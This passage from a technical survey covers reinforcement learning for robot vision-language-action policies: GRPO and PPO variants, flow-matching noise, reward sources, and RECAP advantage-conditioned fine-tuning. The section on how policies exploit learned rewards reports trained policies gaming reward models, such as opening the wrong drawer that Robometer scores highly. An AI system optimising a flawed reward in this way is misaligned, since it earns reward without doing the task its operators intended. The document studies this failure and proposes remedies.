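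If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every return equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. This happens in 43% of groups when the policy succeeds 90% of the time, and in 92% of groups when it succeeds 1% of the time.

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, discard groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and keep sampling until the batch contains only groups with mixed outcomes. They train OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA that outputs several actions at once, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. To encourage the robot to try less likely actions, they raise the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.6, which makes the action probabilities more even, and raise the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28. Under the usual limit, an action with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while an action at 60% can reach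 72%, so the limit mainly holds back rare actions. The group filtering, the higher temperature and the higher clipping limit each raised success on LIBERO-Long, the suite with the longest tasks, by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points.

Trajectory-wise GRPO (TGRPO), from Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *TGRPO*, tries to give individual steps more precise credit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, writes a reward function that gives points for each stage of the task, such as approaching the object. The advantage of step t in attempt i is then

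α₁·Sᵢ,ₜ + α₂·Tᵢ.

S compares an attempt's reward at step t with the other attempts' rewards at the same step, and T compares its total reward with theirs. Suppose that in all four attempts the robot is still reaching for the object at step 20. The rewards at that step are equal, so S is zero. If the total rewards are 100, 80, 80 and 60, T is +1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22, so the step still gets a training signal.

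TGRPO outperformed supervised fine-tuning and PPO overall on the ten LIBERO-Object tasks, with OpenVLA trained on one task at a time. T generally mattered more than S. The best weights α₁ and α₂ varied by task, and the researchers set them by hand.

### Does PPO beat GRPO and DPO?

Liu and colleagues compared PPO, GRPO and DPO on OpenVLA. PPO did better than every version of GRPO they tried, including one in which all attempts in a group began from the same state. It also did better than DPO, which they ran in the trajectory-wise form from GRAPE.

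They hypothesize that GRPO's advantage estimates may be unstable because each robot action changes the situation for the next one. For DPO, they suggest that a sparse reward makes it hard to tell better attempts from worse ones, and that the recorded attempts differ too much from what the policy encounters when it acts.

The comparison covers one simulated pick-and-place task with two random seeds per method. The reward was sparse, so DPO ran without GRAPE's stage costs.

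Chen and colleagues also compared PPO and GRPO, using flow-matching models on LIBERO. π0's success rate rose from 57.6% to 90.0% with GRPO and 96.0% with PPO. π0.5 started at 77.1% and reached 91.5% with GRPO and 97.9% with PPO. PPO again did better, mostly on the harder suites.

The lead is less clear across other studies. *ExToken* (Kong, Qing and colleagues, 2026) lists published LIBERO averages for methods that start from the original OpenVLA. GRAPE scores 80.2%, TGRPO 80.7% and a PPO method 81.0%, against 76.5% for supervised fine-tuning. These figures come from separate studies with different amounts of practice, so we can't rank the methods from them either. Amin and colleagues also got weak results with PPO on data from real robots.

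### Making flow matching trainable

To get the ratio ρ for a flow-matching policy, Chen and colleagues use the noise they add to the generation steps. In their Flow-Noise method, a step of length h becomes

x(τ + h) = x(τ) + h·v + σ·ξ,

where v is the learned direction, ξ is a draw from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the amount of noise. The next point is normally distributed around the center x(τ) + h·v.

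The single motor command from earlier was at 0.3 halfway through the process, with v = 1.0. With h = 0.25 and σ = 0.1, the center of the next point is 0.55. If the draw lands at 0.60 and the attempt goes well, an update might then raise v to 1.2. This would move the center to 0.60 and increase the density at the drawn point by a factor of 1.13, which is the ratio for this step and motor command. Multiplying the factors for all steps and commands gives the ratio for the whole chunk. A small network learns how much noise to add, and the researchers remove this network after training, so the finished robot acts without the added noise.

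Noise added this way also spreads out the final actions. Flow-SDE, the other method in *π_RL*, shifts the center to compensate:

center = x + h·[v − σ²/(2(1 − τ)) · (x − τv)], with variance σ²h.

The term x − τv is the model's estimate of the random noise that the chunk started from. In the example it is 0.3 − 0.5 × 1.0 = −0.2, exactly the original noise. The correction removes a little more of the old noise to make room for the new. (The paper prints the correction for time running in the opposite direction, so its formula looks different.)

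The correction is exact only for very small steps. Before any reinforcement learning, the noise lowered π0's success rate on LIBERO-Spatial from 65.2% to 56.1% with four generation steps, and from 63.8% to 9.4% with one.

Adding more noise during training lowers the initial success rate but can produce a better final policy. Before training, π0 succeeded in 62.3% of its noisy attempts at a noise level of 0.2, compared with 46.6% at 0.8. After 100 training steps, the policy trained at 0.2 succeeded in 73.1% of tests without noise, compared with 98.1% for the policy trained at 0.8. When there is little noise, a small shift in the center of the distribution changes the probability ratio a lot, which leads to large gradients and unstable training.

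Flow-SDE treats each generation step as a separate action, and the reward arrives only after the robot has executed the action chunk. With four generation steps per chunk, the sequence of decisions would be four times as long. The researchers therefore add noise at only one randomly chosen step per chunk. This doubled training speed and reached similar final success.

To save memory, they train only the action expert and freeze the vision-language model. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that PPO also trains the expert only at the values of τ that occur during practice (four values for four steps), whereas imitation covers the whole range from 0 to 1. Turning the noise off afterwards is optional. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) leaves it on during evaluation because its policy is meant to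 keep learning.

### Gains and starting points

The table shows average success rates before and after reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues trained the π models with PPO, and the table gives results for the better of their two noise methods. Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT with GRPO. MetaWorld contains 50 manipulation tasks, CALVIN requires five tasks in a row, and RoboTwin uses two-armed robots.

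| Model | Benchmark | Demonstrations copied first | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | LIBERO | 58 (208 for the Long suite) | 57.6% | 97.6% |
| π0.5 | LIBERO | 40 | 77.1% | 98.3% |
| π0 | ManiSkill | 16,384 | 38.4% | 78.8% |
| π0.5 | ManiSkill | 16,384 | 40.1% | 90.9% |
| π0 | MetaWorld | 2,500 | 50.8% | 85.8% |
| π0.5 | MetaWorld | 2,500 | 43.8% | 70.7% |
| π0 | CALVIN | over 20,000 | 57.5% | 61.7% |
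| π0.5 | CALVIN | over 20,000 | 61.3% | 87.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | LIBERO | 1 per task | 48.9% | 96.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | LIBERO | 50 per task | 91.0% | 99.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | RoboTwin 1.0 | 50 per task | 39.8% | 70.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | RoboTwin 2.0 | 1,000 per task | 38.3% | 68.8% |

The largest LIBERO gains start from checkpoints that the researchers deliberately weakened by withholding demonstrations. π0 gained 40 percentage points, but it finished only 3.4 points above the 94.2% that supervised fine-tuning reaches on the full LIBERO dataset. For π0.5, the lead is 1.4 points. On LIBERO, reinforcement learning mainly replaces demonstrations. With 40 demonstrations and extensive reinforcement learning in simulation, π0.5 did slightly better than with supervised fine-tuning on all 1,692. The ManiSkill gains are stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can improve a model beyond what it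 learns by imitation, because those models had already trained on 16,384 demonstrations.

A model needs some initial ability at a task for reinforcement learning to improve it. Li and colleagues tested different starting checkpoints on five RoboTwin 2.0 tasks. Without any demonstrations for the task, OpenVLA-OFT never succeeded, so it never earned a reward and stayed at 0%. With 100 demonstrations per task, reinforcement learning raised average success from 7.3% to 25.4%, and with 1,000 it raised success from 28.2% to 50.4%. On a two-bottle pickup task, success rose from 1.2% to only 4.3% with a weaker starting checkpoint, but from 29.7% to 68.3% with a stronger one.

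Practice can also produce movements that no demonstrator showed. In every demonstration of moving a can next to a pot, the robot grasped the can, carried it and put it down. After training, the robot sometimes pushed the can into place instead. Both methods earned a reward of 1, so training did not favor grasping.

### Getting more out of each attempt

Kong and colleagues found that a robot's attempts become more alike as reinforcement learning goes on. To test whether this matters, they collected 1,024 attempts per update and trained on only the 512 most varied. This worked as well as training on all 1,024 and much better than training on 512 attempts not chosen for variety. The robot still has to make all 1,024 attempts, so the method doesn't reduce the amount of practice needed.

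ExToken is designed to produce varied attempts from the start. It sorts demonstration videos into six clusters, each representing a different way of doing the task, and gives each cluster its own token. The policy first learns to imitate each cluster when it receives the matching token. During reinforcement learning, different tokens lead it to try different approaches. A small network learns which token works best for a given scene and picks one when the robot is in use. With 512 attempts per update and 100 updates, ExToken averaged a 98.2% success rate on LIBERO, compared with 96.8% for GRPO without the tokens.

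*Z-1* (Zioneer Robot Team, 2026) changes how GRPO forms its groups. Suppose eight robots try to turn on a faucet. Some may fail because they approached it badly, which reveals little about how to turn the handle. In *Z-1*, one robot makes the approach, the simulator copies the state it reaches, and the other attempts continue from there. Differences in the outcome then come from what happens at the faucet. Training ignores the approach, since it is the same in every attempt. Another version branches several times during the approach, so the policy can still learn from part of it. On the faucet task, this version reached a higher success rate, but its training was sometimes unstable.

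Z-1 can also learn from a group in which every attempt succeeds. It multiplies the reward by a discount factor once for each action chunk used, then subtracts the lowest score in the group. With a discount factor of 0.99, attempts that finish after 20 and 40 chunks score 0.82 and 0.67, so their advantages are 0.15 and 0. The usual GRPO formula would give the slower success a negative advantage. When the team tried that formula, the attempts became much shorter, but the success rate rose more slowly.

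Training the vision-language model together with the action expert can work better than freezing it and training the expert alone. It did on a task that requires finding and turning a stove knob, but Chen and colleagues had seen no clear benefit on LIBERO-Long, where the scenes vary little.

Starting from π0.5 after supervised fine-tuning, Z-1 raised average success on 24 simulated kitchen tasks from 67.4% to 80.6%. Sink and faucet tasks improved from 63.2% to 94.3%, while microwave tasks stayed at 94.8%. The team chose the components of the method separately for each task and ran reinforcement learning one task at a time, so the average is across specialist models.

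### Why the practice happens in simulation

The main reason is the number of attempts. ExToken's limited budget of 512 attempts per update for 100 updates still totals 51,200 attempts. At half a minute each, a single real robot would need almost 18 days of continuous operation, plus the time someone takes to put the objects back.

A simulator resets the scene instantly and can start a whole group of attempts from exactly the same state. It can also copy a state halfway through an attempt, which Z-1 requires. Simulation is also safer, because a policy that is exploring moves randomly and fails often, and a simulated arm can hit the table thousands of times without damaging anything.

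Skills learned through reinforcement learning in simulation transfer only partly to real robots. Chen and colleagues built a photorealistic simulation of their own robot and table. A policy trained to copy 20 demonstrations in that simulation failed completely on the real robot, but after reinforcement learning in the simulation it succeeded 40% of the time. Li and colleagues trained a policy on four two-armed tasks only in simulation, then ran 50 real trials of each task. Reinforcement learning raised the average success rate from 17.5% to 38.5%, but the robot still placed a cup correctly in only 10% of trials.

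Learning on real robots is more practical with off-policy methods, which reuse old attempts instead of discarding them after each update. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) applies an off-policy method to four fast-moving tasks, including balancing a ball and kicking one in table soccer. The VLA proposes several action chunks, and a small second network adjusts each one within fixed limits, using the latest camera images. A critic then picks the chunk with the highest expected return. Only the small network learns from the critic, while the VLA continues to learn by imitation, so the method doesn't need the VLA's action probabilities.

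With at most 10 minutes of practice data from the robot, the average number of successes in 30 trials rose from 12.5 (42%) to 29 (97%). Nobody intervened during training. The reward was a simple success signal, which outside a simulator has to come from a hand-written rule or a learned classifier.

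## Where does the reward come from when no simulator reports success?

A real robot has no record of where the carrot is, only camera images and readings from its own joints, and something has to turn those into a number. There are four common sources:

| Source | What is trained | Training data | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Nothing | None | 1 for success or 0 for failure, once per attempt |
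| Success detector | A small classifier or a vision-language model | Attempts labelled as successes or failures | A probability of success, which a threshold turns into 1 or 0 |
| Progress model | Usually a vision-language model | Mostly successful recordings, with labels computed from timing or movement | A score for each step |
| Steps-to-go model | Often a copy of the robot's own model | Demonstrations, labelled with the time left until the goal | The expected number of steps remaining |

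### Success labels and detectors

People's labels are usually the most reliable of the four reward sources, but labeling every attempt takes a lot of work. A single PPO run in *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) needed 5,040 attempts, far more than most people would want to watch and label.

A success detector can judge automatically whether an attempt succeeded. *VLAW* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, to make this judgment from 16 frames of the attempt. The model's yes-or-no answers wrongly reported success too often, so *VLAW* counts an attempt as a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. This threshold produced far fewer false positives on 40 hand-labelled attempts.

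When successes are rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can reward almost as many failures as successes. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts and 50 succeed. A detector that recognizes every success but also accepts 5% of failures will reward the 50 successes and about 48 of the 950 failures. Almost half of the rewarded attempts are failures, and a policy trained to copy the rewarded attempts would copy these failures too. If the robot succeeded half the time, the same detector would reward 500 successes and 25 failures, so under 5% of the rewarded attempts would be failures.

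False positives also affect GRPO, which normally learns nothing from a group of eight failures. With this detector, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the eight gets a reward. If exactly one does, its advantage is +2.65, and training makes every action in that failed attempt more likely.

If these errors were random, they would mostly add noise. With a true success rate of p, the average reward would be p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.95p, which still rises with p, so the best policy would stay the same. But real detectors tend to make mistakes on particular kinds of failure, such as those in which the gripper hides the carrot from the camera. A policy can then earn more reward by failing in that way more often.

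### Paying for progress

Progress models address the credit problem by scoring an attempt step by step.

In *VLA-RL*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2025) get their labels from the robot's movements. They cut recordings of successful attempts wherever the gripper opens or closes, since this usually marks the end of a stage such as grasping. Within each piece, they find the moments when the robot's hand almost stops and label the actions leading up to them as promising. A vision-language model learns to predict those actions, and its score for the robot's own actions becomes an extra reward.

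The researchers trained OpenVLA on the 40 LIBERO tasks with PPO. They report an average success rate of 81.0%, as listed above, and give GRAPE's as 79.2%. On LIBERO-Spatial, success was 84.7% after supervised fine-tuning, 85.8% after PPO without the progress reward and 90.2% with it. The simulator still reported success throughout, and the total reward was the sum of that success signal and the progress reward. The experiment therefore shows that a progress model can supplement a success signal, but not that it can replace one.

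*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the simulator's signal with the output of a model called VLAC. Given two images and an instruction, VLAC estimates how much closer the second image is to the goal than the first. The training label is the time from the first image to the second, divided by the time left after the first. In a demonstration of 100 frames, going from frame 20 to frame 60 covers 40 of the remaining 80 frames, so the label is +50%. If the two images are swapped, the model goes back 40 frames from a point with 40 frames left, so the label is −100%.

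VLAC's training data include more than 3,000 hours of video of people and 1,200 hours of public robot recordings. In 5% of the pairs, the researchers substitute an instruction from another recording and set the progress to zero, so that the model learns to use the instruction. They also train VLAC to detect when a task is done. They label frames from the first 80% of a recording as unfinished and those from the last 5% as finished, and leave out the frames in between because they can't tell exactly when the task was complete.

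VLAC was tested on real robots that swept up rubbish, moved a bowl, unfolded a mat and scooped rice. An 8-billion-parameter version provided the rewards, and a 2-billion-parameter version controlled the robot and learned through PPO. After initial training on about 100 demonstrations, success rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 practice attempts. In the final tests of ten trials per task, the robots succeeded 90%, 80%, 80% and 100% of the time. When an operator also demonstrated movements that the robot had failed to discover, the results were 100%, 100%, 90% and 100%. All of these runs used VLAC's reward, so they don't show how well the robots would have learned from success labels alone.

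The researchers also tested the reward model separately by having it estimate progress throughout recordings and checking whether the estimates rose in the right order. A score of 1 means perfect order and 0 means no relationship. They repeated the test after giving the model one example recording of the task.

| Recordings | Source in training data? | No example | One example |
|---|---|---|---|
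| Bridge | Yes | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| DROID | Yes | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| RT-1 | No | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Dobb-E (camera on the gripper) | No | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| RH20T | No | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| EgoDex (human hands) | No | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| RoboFAC, successful attempts | No | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| RoboFAC, failed attempts | No | 0.30 | 0.41 |

VLAC is far less reliable on some unfamiliar recordings, although one example helps a lot. Its lower scores on failed attempts are a good sign, since progress shouldn't rise steadily in a failure. But most of the table covers successful recordings, and ordering their frames is easier than detecting that a tidy-looking attempt has failed.

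### Estimating the steps left

Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, train one model to predict both the next action and the number of steps left until the goal. If d(o) is the expected number of steps left, the reward for a movement is

rₜ = d(oₜ) − d(oₜ₊₁).

A movement that reduces the estimated number of steps remaining from 20 to 18 earns a reward of 2. Dropping a peg just before inserting it raises the estimate, so the reward is negative. When the estimate falls below a small threshold, the attempt counts as a success. The researchers found this more reliable than training the model to classify success directly. During practice, one copy of the model controls the robot, while a frozen copy provides the rewards.

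On real robots that push blocks around a table, about 20 hours of practice raised success from 62–63% to 87–88%. The robots made about 3% as many attempts during this practice as the full demonstration dataset for the task contains. The result was similar whether the model had first learned to copy 20% or 80% of the demonstrations. One person could supervise all the robots, stepping in mainly when a block fell off the table.

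Their experiment with a simulated two-armed robot shows a limit of rewards that depend on images. The robot had to push a peg all the way into a socket, but none of the cameras showed whether the peg was fully in, so the researchers had to add a bonus based on the simulator's own success check.

Qing, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *PF-RL*, turn the number of steps left into a distance. A small network converts the VLA's internal representation of the current image into a point described by 32 numbers, and does the same for an image of the goal. Training makes the distance between the points match the number of action chunks left. It also pulls the end points of successful attempts at the same task together and pushes them away from those of failed attempts and other tasks. The advantage of a chunk is

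A = D(before) − D(after) − 1,

where D is the distance to the goal. A chunk that reduces the distance from 6 to 4.5 has an advantage of +0.5. Reducing it to 5 gives 0, since one chunk should remove one unit of distance, and making no progress gives −1.

In simulation, PF-RL adds this advantage to GRPO's, which still comes from the simulator's success signal. With OpenVLA-OFT, PF-RL averaged 99.1% success on LIBERO, compared with 97.1% for GRPO alone after the same amount of practice. On four two-armed RoboTwin 2.0 tasks, PF-RL averaged 92% and GRPO 79%. A version that predicted progress as a single number averaged 96.5% on LIBERO. PF-RL reached 98.1% without the training objective that separates the end points, which the single-number version also lacked, so using a distance seems to help.

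On real robots, the researchers trained π0.5 to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to actions with a higher advantage. They used two rounds of 20 attempts per task, and an operator stepped in when the robot got stuck. The table gives success rates for two of the four tasks, with 20 trials per setting. Evo-RL is another method for improving robot policies in rounds.

| Task and conditions | π0.5, imitation only | Evo-RL | π0.5 with PF-RL |
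|---|---|---|---|
| Folding clothes, original | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| New clothes | 65% | 70% | 90% |
| New background | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| New lighting | 55% | 65% | 85% |
| Stacking plates, original | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| New plates | 65% | 85% | 95% |
| New background | 55% | 80% | 90% |
| New lighting | 65% | 85% | 90% |

The advantage over imitation is large, but PF-RL and Evo-RL often differ by only one or two trials. These tests measure the finished policy under new conditions, when it no longer needs the progress estimate.

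### When does paying for progress change the best policy?

Progress rewards can go wrong if the robot can earn the same progress repeatedly. If lifting the carrot earns 0.5 and dropping it costs nothing, lifting and dropping it ten times earns 5. Potential-based shaping prevents this by paying for changes in a score Φ, called the potential:

r′ₜ = rₜ + γΦ(oₜ₊₁) − Φ(oₜ).

Suppose γ = 1 and holding the carrot raises Φ by 0.5. Lifting it then earns 0.5 and dropping it costs 0.5. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate terms cancel. If Φ is set to 0 once the attempt is over, what remains is

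R′ = R − Φ(o₀).

The starting situation doesn't depend on what the robot does next, so every policy loses the same amount and the best policy stays the best even if Φ is wrong. A bad progress estimate can slow learning by pointing the robot in the wrong direction, but it can't make a failure worth more than a success. Ng, Harada and Russell published this result in 1999, and Ghasemipour and colleagues use it to analyze their reward.

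The guarantee requires a correct success reward r. Without one, if γ = 1 and the final score isn't set to 0, an attempt's total reward is Φ(end) − Φ(start). For a given starting image, the total then depends only on the score of the last image. If the instruction is to open the middle drawer, but an open middle drawer scores 0.85 and an open upper drawer scores 0.9, the policy that maximizes reward opens the upper drawer.

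The steps-to-go reward is a mixture. Its discount γ is 0.9, but the reward itself subtracts the two estimates without discounting. With V = −d, we can split it into

r = (1 − γ)·V(oₜ₊₁) + [γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)].

When the estimated number of steps to the goal falls from 20 to 18, the second part of the reward is −16.2 + 20 = 3.8, which is potential-based shaping. The first part is 0.1 × (−18) = −1.8, which penalizes the robot for being far from the goal. The first part defines the robot's objective and comes from the same estimate, so errors in the estimate can change the best policy. It also favors situations from which the demonstrators finished quickly, which keeps the robot near behavior that the model has data on.

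VLAC's rewards don't cancel even if the model reproduces its training labels perfectly. In the earlier example, the reward is +50% for moving forward and −100% for moving back, so a round trip totals −50%. This discourages the robot from going back and forth, but it could also discourage a useful step back. The guarantee doesn't cover VLA-RL's extra reward either, because that reward scores actions and isn't the difference between two potentials. Nothing cancels in PF-RL, because it uses the change in distance as the advantage of a single chunk, without adding up later changes.

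### How policies exploit learned rewards

General-purpose models make scoring mistakes that a person would easily catch. *RoboReward* (2026) gives several examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a failed attempt to pull out a drawer and 2 out of 5 to a successful one. It also gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel it was supposed to put it on.

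Training on such scores can fail completely. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained only on a vision-language model's judgements never completed the nut assembly task, although its predicted reward kept rising.

Exploitation is harder to notice when the robot is also getting better at the task. Luo and colleagues trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight frames. They used single-task diffusion policies, not VLAs. Success rose 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but failures from opening the wrong drawer also rose 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own measure of completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. RoboReward-8B, another reward model, had the same problem as Robometer.

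The trained policies behaved similarly on a real robot. With Robometer's reward, success rose from 10.8% to 17.5%, but wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2%, so after training the robot opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one.

In the usual test, which pairs a random success with a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, little better than chance. Most failures in the usual test were easy to recognize because the robot achieved very little.

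Preference optimization in effect multiplies the probability of each attempt by exp(r/β) and rescales, which explains why successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common. Before training, Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and about 0.18 for the rest. If β = 0.5 and each attempt gets the average score of its type, the formula predicts that successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. The measured results were about 27% and 25%. Wrong-drawer failures gain probability at the expense of the low-scoring failures, so they can become more common without scoring higher than successes. A stronger KL penalty slows this shift but doesn't remove its cause.

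Too much practice can also undo earlier gains. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that success could fall if they continued training after it had peaked.

Learned simulators, or "world models", can also produce false rewards. They generate a video of what would happen if the robot took certain actions, and the video may show something impossible. *HaWMPO* (2026) gives less weight to attempts where the world model seems unreliable. This raised OpenVLA-OFT's average success on three LIBERO suites from 48.7% to 63.7%, 6.9 points higher than with WMPO, an earlier world-model method.

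### Remedies

Checking a small sample before training can reveal the problem. Luo and colleagues run the untrained policy between 120 and 512 times, have a person or the simulator label the outcomes, and check whether wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they are likely to replace. In all nine of their studies, this check correctly predicted whether training would make those failures more common, and they made seven of the predictions before training. The check still depends on someone thinking of the kind of failure to look for.

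The researchers also corrected the reward in simulation. After each attempt, they put every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, render the images again and give the new images to Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earns nothing extra. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, about the same as with the simulator's own reward. On a block-stacking task, Robometer's original reward had raised wrong-block failures from 20% to 69%. The corrected reward eliminated these failures and raised success from 19% to 82%. A real robot can't undo part of a scene this way, but it can use a policy trained with the corrected reward in simulation.

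Training on more failures can improve the reward model. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) finds that a world model predicts outcomes much less accurately when its training data lacks attempts that almost succeeded. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) trains a progress model on recordings from outside the usual conditions and gives it the history of the attempt as well as the current images. With this model's rewards, a real robot completed 71 of 80 insertions.

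Ensembles combine the scores of several reward models, so that one model's mistake has less effect on the reward. This works best when the models make different mistakes. Robometer and RoboReward-8B both gave high scores to the wrong drawer, so averaging their scores would not have corrected the error.

The reward can also be computed without judging outcomes. In *Towards Long-Lived Robots*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) reward a VLA for producing action chunks close to those in a demonstration. This requires neither a reward model nor practice on a robot. But an exact copy of the demonstration earns the highest reward, so a policy that found a better way of doing the task would be rewarded less.

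### Can a robot learn about an object that its reward model doesn't know?

A reward model has to score better attempts higher than worse ones, though it can be inaccurate in other ways. If it gives the same score to every attempt with an unfamiliar object, the policy can't learn from those attempts.

A reward model sometimes works well on a new object. Ghasemipour and colleagues replaced the blocks on their table with a plastic banana, which appeared in none of the robot demonstrations. A banana tends to spin when pushed, so the robot had to learn a different way of pushing. In about eight hours of practice on two robots, success rose from 63% to 85%. The reward model started as PaLI, a general vision-language model, which may have helped it generalize to the banana. The policy succeeded often from the start, so this result doesn't show that the method works when a policy almost always fails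 at first.

The same study shows that a weaker reward model limits learning. The same starting policy improved less with a reward model whose vision and language parts had been trained separately. Even when trained on 80% of the demonstrations, this model led to worse results than a PaLI reward model trained on 20%. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) found something similar on LIBERO-Goal, where the reward model was less accurate and so the policy improved less, though it still did better than before practice.

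Qing and colleagues trained their progress model on nine tasks from a LIBERO suite and then used it while the robot practised the tenth. The robot learned faster with this model than with one that predicted progress as a single number. But the progress model kept learning during practice, and the goal point for the new task came from the robot's own successful attempts. The method therefore still needed some successes and a way to recognize them.

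According to *SARM2* (2026), reward models built for a single task tend to be more accurate but need new annotations for each task, while general ones are often too coarse for long tasks. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that rewording an instruction can change the score of the same attempt. People may therefore still need to label some of the robot's own attempts with a new object, including failures that never appear in demonstrations.

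## How does advantage-conditioned fine-tuning work, and what has it achieved?

Advantage-conditioned fine-tuning trains a policy on actions labeled good or bad, then gives it the "good" label at run time so that it produces good actions. Amin and colleagues introduced the best-known version, RECAP, in November 2025. They used it to train π*0.6, a version of π0.6 that takes the label as an extra input. People mark which attempts succeed, so the only learned evaluator RECAP needs is a value function, which is used to identify the moments in an attempt that went well.

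### One round of RECAP

The researchers first pretrain the policy and the value function on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks. To teach the robot a particular task, they then follow these steps:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained policy on demonstrations of the task, with the label fixed at "positive". This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
2. Let the robot attempt the task. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
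3. Fine-tune the pretrained value function on all the data for the task so far.
4. Use the value function to label the recorded actions, and fine-tune the pretrained policy on them.
5. Return to step 2 with the new policy.

In each round, steps 3 and 4 start from the pretrained checkpoints, not from the previous round's models. Amin and colleagues found that this helped keep the policy from drifting over several rounds. Data from earlier rounds stay in the training set.

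The reward is −1 for each step before the last. For the last step, it is 0 if the attempt succeeds and −C if it fails, where C is a large number. The return from any moment in a successful attempt is therefore minus the number of steps left, so faster successes have higher returns. A larger C gives reliability more weight relative to speed. If C were 10,000, an extra percentage point of failure risk would lower the expected return by about as much as 100 extra steps, or two seconds at the robot's 50 commands per second.

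The value function is a separate vision-language model with a 670-million-parameter backbone. It takes the camera images and the instruction as input and predicts the return. The researchers scale the returns for each task to between −1 and 0 and divide that range into 201 bins. The model gives each bin a probability, much as a language model does for each token, and training raises the probability of the bin that contains the actual return. The value is the average of the bins, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives 80% to −0.2 (a fairly quick success) and 20% to −1 (a failure), the value is −0.36.

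RECAP estimates the advantage by looking 50 steps, or one second, ahead:

A = −50 + V(oₜ₊₅₀) − V(oₜ), measured in steps.

Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and the value function predicts 3,000 more steps. If it predicts 2,900 one second (50 steps) later, the advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = +50, because 50 steps of work reduced the predicted remaining time by 100 steps. If the shirt slips and the prediction rises to 3,100, the advantage is −150. During pretraining, the researchers use the actual return from the rest of the recording instead of looking one second ahead. This gives a noisier estimate but requires running the value function only once.

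An action gets a positive label if its advantage exceeds a threshold that differs between tasks. In pretraining, the researchers choose thresholds that make about 30% of the demonstration data positive. In fine-tuning, the share is usually about 40% of the robot's latest attempts. For folding T-shirts and shorts it is about 10%, because the robot already succeeded at that task, but slowly, and the researchers wanted it to learn from its fastest moments. An operator's corrections always count as positive, on the assumption that experts correct mistakes well.

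The label is text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". It comes after the instruction and the model's own description of the next sub-task, such as "pick up the coffee cup", and just before the actions. Training omits the label 30% of the time, so the same network also learns to predict actions without it.

### Why asking for "positive" improves the policy

Bayes' rule gives the policy that results from conditioning on the label:

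π(a | o, positive) = π_ref(a | o) · P(positive | o, a) / P(positive | o).

Here π_ref is the policy that produced the data, a mixture of human operators and earlier versions of the robot's policy. Suppose it chooses between two grasps with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The first gets a positive label 20% of the time and the second 70%. The same grasp can get different labels because what happens in the next second varies and the value estimates are noisy. Multiplying each grasp's probability by its rate of positive labels gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, which add up to 0.40. Dividing by that total gives new probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, so the better grasp is now the more likely one. The share of positive actions rises from 40% to 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 55%.

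Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, prove a general version of this result. Multiply the reference policy by any non-negative function f that rises with the advantage, and rescale. The average advantage of the new policy is then

E[f(A)·A] / E[f(A)],

where both averages are over the reference policy's actions. The reference policy's own average advantage is zero, so the top of the fraction is the covariance of f(A) and A. This can't be negative if f rises with A, so the new policy is at least as good as the old one. The result assumes that the advantages are correct and that the network reproduces the new distribution exactly. It also becomes less reliable if the new policy reaches very different situations from the old one.

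The formula also implies that if the reference policy gives an action zero probability, conditioning leaves it at zero. New behavior therefore has to come from the policy's randomness or an operator's corrections, and Amin and colleagues describe this way of exploring as relatively naive.

### Turning up the guidance

Conditioning can be strengthened after training. The general formula is

π_new(a | o) ∝ π_ref(a | o) · [π(a | o, positive) / π_ref(a | o)]^β,

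where β is the guidance strength. (Unlike the β of the KL penalty, a larger value here takes the policy further from the reference.) At β = 1, the result is the conditioned policy, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. At β = 2, the two grasps get 0.6 × (0.3/0.6)² = 0.15 and 0.4 × (0.7/0.4)² = 1.225. Rescaled, these are about 0.11 and 0.89.

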